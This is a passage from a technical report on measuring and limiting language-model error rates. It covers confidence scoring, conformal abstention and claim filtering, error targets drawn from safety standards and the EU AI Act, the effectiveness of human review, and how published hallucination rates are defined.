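Wang and Zhang tested 24 scoring methods that need only a model's written output, and none was consistently best. They used GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models on four question sets, with 500 questions per test and five samples per question for methods that relied on sampling. Methods that compared several candidate answers generally did well, as did hybrids that combined different signals. One hybrid, BSDetector, gives 70% of the weight to agreement between answers and 30% to the model's own assessment of its answer. GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers, so the results also depend on how accurately it graded them.

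In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) also compared methods that use token probabilities. The table shows how often a correct answer had a higher score than a wrong one in their tests of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Guessing would give 50%. The agreement score, Deg, measures how similar the sampled answers are to one another.

| Score | Trivia questions | School mathematics |
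|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 67.6% | 47.3% |
| Average token probability | 71.0% | 38.7% |
| Stated confidence | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Agreement (Deg) | 69.9% | 45.7% |
| Semantic entropy | 69.9% | 45.9% |
| BSDetector | 72.3% | 34.7% |

On trivia, agreement was no better than the average token probability, which takes much less computation. On mathematics, most scores did worse than guessing, but the model had to answer without writing out any working and was rarely right, so those figures are based on few correct answers. Across four models with 1 to 4 billion weights and seven measures of quality, Deg and a similar agreement score ranked best overall, followed by the probability of the whole answer. Scores based on self-assessment improved by 7% to 10% from the smaller to the larger model in each family, so stated confidence may do better in large commercial models than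 it did here.

The agreement score has a clearer advantage when answers are longer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro and set cutoffs meant to keep wrong answers below 10% of all questions. On a set of scheduling puzzles with many long answers, they withheld answers to 11.2% of questions when using the agreement score, and 6.5% were answered wrongly. When they used the probability of the whole answer instead, they withheld 21.9%, and 8.4% were answered wrongly. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores performed about equally well.

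Wang and Zhang excluded methods that need access to a model's internals, and Ou and colleagues included no trained probe among the 16 methods they ran on short answers. Neither study tested checking answers against retrieved sources.

### Error rate against coverage

Suppose a system ranks 100 answers by score and divides them into five groups of 20. From the highest-scoring group to the lowest, the groups contain 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 false answers. Lowering the cutoff to include one more group at a time gives these results:

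| Coverage | False answers given | Error rate among answers | False answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5.0% | 1% |
| 40% | 3 | 7.5% | 3% |
| 60% | 7 | 11.7% | 7% |
| 80% | 15 | 18.8% | 15% |
| 100% | 28 | 28.0% | 28% |

The error-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers given against coverage. If the score were unrelated to truth, the curve would be flat at 28%, because the declined answers would be wrong as often as the others. A score that ranked every true answer above every false one would let the system give all 72 true answers before the first false one.

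The average error rate understates the risk of extending coverage. Going from 60% to 80% coverage raises the error rate by only about 7 points, but 8 of the 20 extra answers per 100 questions are false. Those answers are worth giving only if the confidence threshold t, derived earlier, is below 60%.

The last column of the table equals coverage multiplied by the error rate among answers. It falls whenever a system declines more questions, even at random, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean users can trust the answers.

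### A test of self-questioning

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) measured several points on such curves for a method called Chain-of-Self-Questioning. The model lists the information it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average rating reaches a cutoff. For comparison, the same models reasoned step by step and had to answer every question.

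In the main test, 11 models answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In a smaller test, five of the models answered 300 open questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

| Questions | Cutoff | Coverage | Wrong, share of all questions | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | None | 100% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
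| TruthfulQA | 0.50 | 94.5% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.80 | 93.7% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.90 | 87.6% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Natural Questions | None | 100% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.90 | 83.0% | 27.4% | 33.0% |

Şenol reports that a cutoff of 0.90 reduced wrong answers on TruthfulQA by 32%, measured as a share of all questions, including those the models declined. Declining the same number of questions at random would have lowered that share from 13.1% to about 11.5%. Among the questions the models answered, the error rate fell by only about a fifth. Both the share of wrong answers and the error rate fell for all 11 models.

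At this cutoff, each model declined about 100 questions on average. The same models had answered 69% of those correctly when they had to answer. The method was still better than declining questions at random, since 31% of the declined questions would have been wrong, compared with 13% overall. But it takes three calls to the model instead of one, and Şenol didn't compare it with asking for a confidence score.

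The TruthfulQA results are also odd. When prompted for an answer alone, eight of the 11 models, including Mistral 7B and GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2%. Models that differ so much in size would normally differ in accuracy too. Faulty questions might cap the models' scores at the same level, or the test set-up might be flawed, so the results need replication.

With a confidence cutoff of 0.90, the error rate was 10% on one set of questions and 33% on the other. The sets also differ in format, but a developer still can't infer the error rate from the cutoff alone. Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.80 changed almost nothing, because the models' confidence ratings were bunched together. To measure a cutoff's effect, a developer needs labelled questions from the intended use.

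### Choosing a cutoff with labelled questions

A developer could collect labelled questions, called a calibration set, and choose the lowest cutoff at which the measured error rate is acceptable. But that cutoff may look good on the sample only by luck, so statistical methods leave a margin for chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that these methods control different quantities, so their guarantees don't form a single scale from weak to strong.

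#### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only some questions in order to be more accurate on those. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives this guarantee for a system that solves mathematics problems: if the method finds an acceptable cutoff, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate among accepted answers is at most ε. The method assumes that calibration and future questions are independent draws from the same population. It works as follows:

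1. The developer fixes the whole system and a list of possible cutoffs before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each cutoff, the developer counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate.
3. The developer chooses from the cutoffs whose upper limit is no more than ε.

Suppose a cutoff accepts 200 calibration answers and four are wrong. The measured error rate is 2%, but the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard calculation for proportions, gives an upper limit of about 4.5% with 95% confidence. If the developer tries five cutoffs, each limit needs 99% confidence to keep the chance of any limit failing below 5%, which raises the upper limit to about 5.7%. Choosing the cutoff on one labelled set and testing it on another avoids this correction but requires more labels.

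*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) provides a similar guarantee for any confidence score. The guarantee depends on the counted errors, so it holds even when the score is poor, but the system then declines more questions.

#### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use past labelled cases to set limits on future errors without assuming much about how the model works. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use one to choose the lowest cutoff that satisfies

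(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions, W is the number the system would answer wrongly at that cutoff, and α is the chosen limit. With 199 questions and a 10% limit, W can be at most 19.

The method guarantees that the probability of answering a new question wrongly is at most α, averaged over the draws of both the calibration set and the new question. Declining to answer does not count as an error. The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition.

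This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not the error rate among answers. In the earlier example, a system that answered 60% of questions would meet a 7% limit even though 11.7% of its answers were false. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that the share of all questions answered wrongly never rises as the cutoff rises. The error rate among answers can rise, because a higher cutoff may remove mostly true answers.

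The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. A developer has only one set, and the cutoff it produces may allow an error rate above α. A guarantee that holds for 95% of calibration sets needs a larger margin. With 1,000 calibration questions, the simplest such method adds 3.9 percentage points to the measured error, and more refined methods add less. The average guarantee adds at most 0.1.

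In the tests on scheduling puzzles, the average guarantee held for every size of calibration set, but small sets left more questions unanswered. With 15 calibration questions and a 10% limit, the formula allows no errors, and the model declined to answer about half of the test questions on average when using one version of the agreement score. With 3,200 calibration questions, it declined 12%.

With a calibration set of ten questions, one of the supposedly stricter methods averaged 12.3% wrong answers, above the 10% limit. A valid 95% bound can't support any cutoff with so few questions, so the system should have declined to answer every question. The calculation or the published table probably contains a mistake.

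#### Removing weak claims from long answers

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove doubtful claims from an answer and keep the rest, so a model doesn't have to decline a whole biography because of one doubtful date. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate claims, the system scores each one and drops those below a cutoff, and GPT-4 combines the rest into a new answer. The best of their practical scores was frequency, which counts how many of five alternative answers contain the claim.

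For each calibration question, the researchers find the lowest cutoff for which every remaining claim is supported, both at that cutoff and at all higher ones. They then sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 25 questions and α = 20%, this is the 21st cutoff.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, a reference source supports every claim in a new filtered answer. The probability is again an average over the calibration set and the new question, which must be exchangeable. The guarantee covers only the claims that remain after filtering, so an empty answer counts as correct. It also assumes that combining the remaining claims neither adds nor removes any.

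Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Removing roughly half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies raised the share with no unsupported claims from 25–30% to about 80%. On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully supported answers by about 15 points. On competition mathematics, removing about a tenth of the claims produced the same gain.

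The results matched the chosen targets closely on average. But when the researchers repeatedly split each set into 25 calibration and 25 test questions, the share of fully supported answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Much of that variation would come from testing on only 25 answers.

Filtering can also change what an answer is about. GPT-4's original answer about John Estes listed four people with that name and included a note that more information was needed. After filtering, the answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. The remaining claims may all be true, but a user who meant someone else would no longer learn that the name was ambiguous.

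### Where the guarantees fail

#### New kinds of question

All of these guarantees require future questions to resemble the calibration set. If a company calibrates a support assistant on questions from its existing customers and then launches it in another country, the old limit may no longer hold. The guarantee in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* also assumes that every part of the pipeline stays fixed, so a new model version, prompt or search tool requires a new calibration.

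#### Averages that hide bad subgroups

A system can meet its overall limit on false answers and still be unreliable on one subject. Suppose 90% of its answers concern general facts and 1% of those are false, while the other 10% concern drug doses and 11% of those are false. The overall error rate is 2%. Conformal guarantees have the same weakness because they average over all questions. A developer who wants a limit for drug doses has to calibrate on questions about drug doses, which requires enough labelled examples.

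#### Errors that the model repeats

A model that has learned a false fact may give it in every sample. The samples then agree perfectly and semantic entropy is zero, just as for a well-known truth. If the labels are accurate, the guarantee still holds because calibration counts these errors, but the chosen error limit can be impossible to reach. For example, if 4% of the answers on which all samples agree are false, no cutoff on agreement can reduce the error rate among answers to 2%. The system would have to decline every question or use a different score.

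Comparing answers from different models may help, since the models don't always make the same mistakes. Wang and Zhang cite work by Xue and colleagues in which even a weaker second model provided useful extra information. Checking sources could help for the same reason.

#### Labels from an imperfect grader

Calibration controls the errors that the grader finds. If the true error rate among answers is e, a grader with a false-approval rate of m that never rejects a true answer marks only a share e(1 − m) of the answers wrong. A measured error rate of r therefore means a true error rate of

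e = r/(1 − m)

With m = 0.3, a measured rate of 2% corresponds to a true rate of about 2.9%. To keep the true rate below 2%, the developer has to calibrate to a measured rate of 1.4%. A certified upper limit needs the same correction, and uncertainty in m adds to the uncertainty in the result.

The relevant m is the one for answers above the cutoff, which may be higher than the average for all false answers. If fluent, plausible answers tend to get both high confidence scores and the grader's approval, the false answers that pass the cutoff will also be the ones the grader tends to miss. Experts should therefore check a sample of accepted answers.

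False rejections matter a lot when errors are rare. If the grader approves 30% of wrong answers (m = 0.3) and also rejects 1% of true ones, a measured error rate of 2% means a true error rate of only about 1.4%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allowed for false approvals by adding a margin to the measured error rate. The number of real errors can't exceed the errors the grader finds plus the false answers it approves, so they estimated the number of false approvals by checking 100 answers by hand. For trivia questions, where they found no grading mistakes, they concluded that the expected true error rate was at most 1 percentage point above the measured one. For the scheduling puzzles, where the model graded itself, the margin was 5 points. One of the error limits they tested on those puzzles was 5%, so a system that exactly met it could have answered up to 10% of the questions wrongly.

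Mohri and Hashimoto labelled all the answers themselves and checked the facts with Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels from earlier studies.

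## Setting and testing an error-rate target for high-stakes use

Calibration can hold a system to an error limit, but someone has to choose that limit. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title, and refusing to answer can also do harm. A developer who puts rough numbers on these consequences can calculate the minimum probability of being correct at which the system should give an answer.

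### From consequences to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer is worth v, a false one causes a loss of L, and declining costs a. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth pv − (1 − p)L on average, and declining is worth −a. Answering is better when

p > (L − a)/(v + L)

With v = 1 and a = 0, this is the threshold L/(1 + L) from the scoring rules. The harm from declining matters more outside a benchmark, because a person who gets no answer may wait, guess, or ask somebody less reliable. The table uses invented situations with v = 1 and L = 99, so a false answer does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

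| What happens if the system declines | Cost a | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist answers at once | 0 | 99% |
| The user waits for a reply | 1 | 98% |
| Nobody else can answer in time | 50 | 49% |

The loss from an error is the same in all three rows, so a developer can't set the threshold from the danger of errors alone. A good fallback, such as a pharmacist on call, makes a strict threshold practical.

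Subtracting the threshold from 1 gives the highest acceptable chance of error, (v + a)/(v + L). When L is large, doubling it roughly halves this chance. If experts can't agree whether an error is 50 or 200 times as bad as a correct answer is good, and declining to answer does no harm, the acceptable chance is between 0.5% and 2%. That range is wide, but even its upper end rules out a system that is wrong one time in ten.

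#### A threshold is not an average

The formula applies to each answer separately, whereas most published error rates are averages over many answers. Suppose a well-calibrated system answers whenever its confidence is at least 90%, and its confidences are spread evenly between 90% and 100%. Its average error rate is 5%, although its least certain answers have a 10% chance of being wrong. Raising the threshold to 99% would cut the average to 0.5%, but the system would give only a tenth as many answers.

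A good average error rate can also include answers that the system should have withheld. If 98 answers are certain to be right and two are coin flips, the average error rate is 1%, which seems to meet a 99% threshold. But with L = 99 and no penalty for declining, each coin flip loses 49 points on average. A contract or regulation that limits only the average would permit both coin flips.

### Four views of what is acceptable

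#### Ceilings graded by severity

Safety engineers set stricter limits where a failure would do more harm. The best-known example is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as automatic shutdown systems at chemical plants. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, designers analyse the hazards, decide which protective functions they need, and give each function a target failure rate. A developer could set similar targets for a language model, allowing, say, one error in 50 answers about opening hours but one in 10,000 about drug doses.

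*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers legal criteria for adjusting controls, such as human oversight and technical robustness, in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't set error rates.

A ceiling on the error rate is useful mainly because someone other than the developer can set it before the system exists. The developer then can't excuse injuries to a few people by pointing to convenience for many others. However, a ceiling doesn't account for the harm from declining to answer, and a system that refuses every question satisfies it. The target therefore also needs a minimum for coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

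#### Parity with a competent person

People also make mistakes, so rejecting a model that makes fewer would leave users worse off. On this view, the right target is the error rate of a competent professional doing the same work.

Evidence for this view comes from trials that compare models with professionals. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through diagnostic cases with or without a language model. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher (confidence interval 2 to 30) than the physicians who used conventional resources. The researchers designed the trial to measure how much the model helped physicians, so it's evidence for this view more than an endorsement of it.

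A baseline from past human work can serve the same purpose. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audits scientific references that match no known publication. Typing and matching errors produced some of these references before language models existed, so the researchers attribute only the increase over the earlier rate to hallucination.

A model can have the same average error rate as doctors and still pose different risks. Different doctors make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice them, but a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it to everyone who asks. Comparing them on written cases also leaves out a physician's ability to examine the patient, ask another question or refer the case to a specialist. Matching the human error rate is a reasonable minimum for replacing a person, but it doesn't help set a target for tasks that nobody currently does or where the human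 error rate is too high.

#### Weighing costs and benefits

The threshold formula is based on a third view, that the acceptable error rate depends on what correct answers, errors and refusals are each worth. Kalai and colleagues want evaluation scores to approximate how useful each response is in its context.

This is the only one of the four views that counts the harm of an unanswered question, and it explains why the same error rate can be acceptable in one setting but not another. Its weakness is its inputs, because different harms are hard to compare and the developer who supplies the numbers usually benefits from a low value of L. The people who bear the loss may also differ from those who gain from the answers, and adding losses and gains together hides this.

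#### Independent checking

Some clinicians argue that no error rate is low enough for a model to work unchecked. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, a review of AI in ear, nose and throat medicine, holds that continuous physician supervision is essential because language models invent references and vary in reliability across clinical settings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* concludes that the evidence on using chatbots to answer patients' messages justifies only a small supervised trial, with a clinician editing every draft before it goes out. Raters preferred a chatbot's replies to physicians' in 78.6% of evaluations, but the questions came from a public forum and nobody measured health outcomes.

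The best argument for this view is that an error rate describes past cases. A patient can't use it to tell whether a particular answer is false, and the rate may change when the questions do. A second check gives some protection against both problems. But the argument depends on the checker catching a large share of the errors, and measured catch rates are often low.

These views are more compatible than they appear. A regulator could limit the rate of the worst errors, require the system to do at least as well as the people it replaces, let the developer weigh trade-offs within that limit, and require review where reviewers have been shown to catch errors. The remaining disagreement is over who sets the numbers and whether a low enough error rate can ever make review unnecessary.

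### Where law and standards name a number

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life but names no figure. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, for example through backups. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

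appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the neighbouring provisions on robustness and security. A compliance checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a yes-or-no question on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A system with a high error rate could presumably get a "yes" if its provider documented the rate.

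Leaving out a numerical target is defensible in a law that covers both credit assessment and machinery, but letting the provider choose the metric is riskier. A declared error rate of 2% could be a share of answers, questions or individual claims, so buyers can compare declared rates only if the instructions also state the metric's definition, the coverage and the grader.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late:

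- From 2 December 2027, it applies to the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples, and the original date for these was 2 August 2026.
- From 2 August 2028, it applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices.
- Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

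According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how providers can comply. Numerical targets may appear in those standards, or in the guidelines the Commission must issue on applying Articles 8 to 15.

Device regulators may set the accuracy requirement for medical AI. Under the amended Act, the Commission can limit some requirements where existing product law protects people equally well. The amendment also excludes functions intended solely for convenience or user assistance from the definition of a "safety component". An assistant built into a machine could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if operators rely on its answers.

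#### Safety standards

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists them as failures per demand for systems that act only occasionally, such as an emergency valve, and as failures per hour for systems that work continuously.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
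| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats one dangerous failure per billion hours as the lowest rate anyone can claim for a system working continuously.

These limits don't transfer directly to language models because they describe how often a protective function fails to act, which is a different event from a chatbot making a false statement. The causes also differ. IEC (2022), the organisation behind the standard, distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures such as software errors, wrong specifications and human error. A worn valve fails at a roughly predictable rate, but how often a model repeats a false fact depends on how often users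 ask about it. The method of deriving a target from a hazard transfers better than the figures do.

### How many test cases a target needs

Suppose an evaluator checks n randomly chosen answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

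| Error rate to rule out | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These figures assume the checker catches every error. If it misses 30% of them, showing that a model meets a target of one error in 1,000 answers requires about 4,300 clean answers instead of about 3,000.

A test of this kind often fails systems that meet the target. A system with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the target of one in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 answers without an error. The evaluator can allow for a few errors by planning a longer test. With one error, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, and with three it is about 7.8/n. A test that permits three errors therefore needs about 7,750 answers, and the same system would pass it 46% of the time. The evaluator has to fix the length in advance, because adding cases after a failure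 until the figures look acceptable gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

Results from small tests can look more impressive than they are. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested programs that look for hallucinations in peer reviews of scientific papers. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B trained for this task found all 20 hallucinations that experts had marked in 1,161 real reviews. With only 20 cases, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 14% on the share it misses, so a detector that misses one hallucination in eight could have produced the same perfect score. The calculation also excludes any hallucinations the experts may have overlooked.

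The labour of checking written answers limits what testing can establish about them. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft in a simulation. At that pace, checking 3,000 answers would take 225 hours, and 30,000 would take 2,250. For the strictest hourly rate in IEC 61508, the formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Nobody can demonstrate that rate by testing the finished system alone, so engineers have to rely on evidence about its components and design.

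The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent draws from real use. Checking 3,000 rewordings of 100 questions is closer to checking 100 cases than 3,000. Testing a separate limit for drug doses requires about 3,000 error-free answers on drug doses alone.

### How errors accumulate

An error rate that is acceptable for a single claim can be far too high for a whole document. If a document makes 50 claims and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For such a document to be error-free 99% of the time, the error rate per claim can be no higher than about 1 in 5,000.

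Real figures lead to a similar result. In *What's Going On With Me*, GPT-4 rewrote hospital discharge letters for patients. Raters judged 756 of 860 sentences medically correct and 31 incorrect, and put the other 73 in neither group. At that error rate of 3.6% per sentence, a 20-sentence letter would have only a 48% chance of containing no incorrect sentences if the errors were independent. GPT-4 is an old model, so this example is more useful for its arithmetic than for its error rate.

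Errors often aren't independent, which can raise or lower the share of answers that contain one. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about sets of documents, as a reporter might use them. Hallucinations tended to cluster, and 12 of 40 answers contained at least one. If each answer makes 50 claims and 1% of claims are false, there is on average one error for every two answers. Half of all answers are then faulty if no two errors share an answer, but only a tenth are if errors always come in groups of five. An evaluator therefore has to count faulty answers directly, because the per-claim rate doesn't show how many answers are safe to use.

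Dependence does more harm when a model acts on its own earlier output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes simple repetition, where more steps create more chances for error, from contamination, where an agent stores a false result and reuses it. In a cascade, one error affects several later steps. An agent that misreads an account number at step 3 may pay the wrong person even if it does everything else correctly.

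The same study cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time and a 50-step run about 60%. Short runs are therefore a sensible precaution, provided the person catches errors.

Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that safety engineers add up the failure rates of every component in a chain and compare the total with the limit for the whole system. A developer could do the same for a pipeline that searches, summarises and drafts. If the limit is one false answer per 100, the three stages together can't introduce more than one error per 100 answers, unless a later stage catches some of them.

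### Human review as a component

Human review is one way to catch false answers, but reviewers also make mistakes. If a share e of a system's answers is false and reviewers correct a share c of those, users receive false answers at a rate of e(1 − c), plus any that the reviewers introduce. In the threshold formula, the loss from an error falls from L to (1 − c)L.

Measured values of c vary widely. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of 88%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught more large errors (55%) than small ones (29%). Even when they noticed a problem, they rarely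 changed their own rating.

The rate was still lower for replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to an epocrates summary, 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt with the errors inadequately, which implies that 25% to 35% corrected them.

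The table applies these rates to a system that gives false answers 2% of the time. The threshold column uses v = 1, L = 99 and no penalty for declining, and leaves out the cost of the review.

| Material under review | Share of errors caught | Errors that reach users | Threshold with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition notes | 88% | 0.2% | 92% |
| AI ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 1.1% | 98% |
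| Draft replies to patients | 25–35% | 1.3–1.5% | 98–99% |

Only the reviewers of dictated notes would justify a noticeably lower threshold, and they had the advantage of being able to compare the text with what somebody had said. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the system don't reliably help. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes the paradox that only somebody who already has the right answer can be sure of not being misled. Omissions are also hard to catch, because a reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page.

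#### Reviewers who see the answer first

A reviewer who reads the model's answer before forming an opinion isn't an independent check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

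| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose a radiologist working alone would rate 80% of mammograms correctly and the AI is right 98% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.4% of cases. But if the radiologist follows wrong suggestions as often as these radiologists did, both would be wrong in 1.1% to 1.6% of cases, about three to four times as many.

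The formulas for backup systems in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) include a factor, β, for failures with a common cause, which disable both channels at once. The same principle applies to checks on a model's answers. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both. If half of each check's misses have a common cause, more than 5% get past both. A second model trained on similar text, or a reviewer who relies on the same web page as the model, may add much less protection than its accuracy suggests.

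The mammogram experiment measured how people responded to simulated advice, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so its figures don't predict error rates in a hospital. Most other trials also include far more errors than a good system would make. This might make reviewers suspicious, so that they catch more errors than they would in a real job, where nearly everything they read is correct.

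#### Improving the check

Training users doesn't solve the problem on its own. NEJM Clinician reports on a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones.

Cues shown at the moment of decision seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose suggestions were wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a coloured rating for each suggestion, based on the average verdict of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval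 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

A developer can also have people review only the doubtful answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Systems with nearly equal accuracy can therefore need different amounts of human review, presumably because one is better at identifying its doubtful answers.

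Automatic screening involves a similar choice. The trained detector in *HalluPeer* flagged 272 of the 1,161 peer reviews to find all 20 hallucinations, so more than nine in ten flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 and raised a false alarm on 0.3% of the sound reviews, about three. Reading about 250 more reviews to find three more hallucinations is worthwhile if a missed hallucination could do serious harm, but hardly worthwhile if it would only cause embarrassment. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* also warns that verifying answers against the source documents may cancel out the time the tool saves.

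Since c depends so much on the task, a developer has to measure it for the actual reviewers. One method is to plant known errors in the reviewers' normal queue at a realistic frequency, without telling them which answers are affected. The developer then removes any errors they miss before the answers reach users. By the same formula used for clean test results, reviewers would have to catch 59 out of 59 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of errors like these.

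## Error rates measured in current models and products

Published error rates for language models range from about 1% to more than 80%, and the same family of models can appear at both ends. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the error rates of OpenAI's GPT-5 models can be as low as around 1% on LongFact, a benchmark about well-documented subjects. On the paper's own, harder benchmark, four versions of GPT-5 had rates between 65% and 85%. Interpreting a rate requires knowing what it is a share of, who judged the answers, and whether the researchers looked for difficult questions.

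### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer them without search or other tools. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate". Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

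The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. An earlier copy of Artificial Analysis' results page also lists the 57% accuracy. The model therefore failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly. It answered 37% of all questions wrongly, which is 86% of that 43%, and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 6%.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it answered wrongly or declined, which is 25 out of 50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 25 errors, but the rate becomes 25 out of 30, or 83%. Meanwhile, the error rate among its answers falls from 33% to 26%. The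 published rate is useful for measuring how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, but it doesn't measure how often the model's answers are false.

#### Version 1.1

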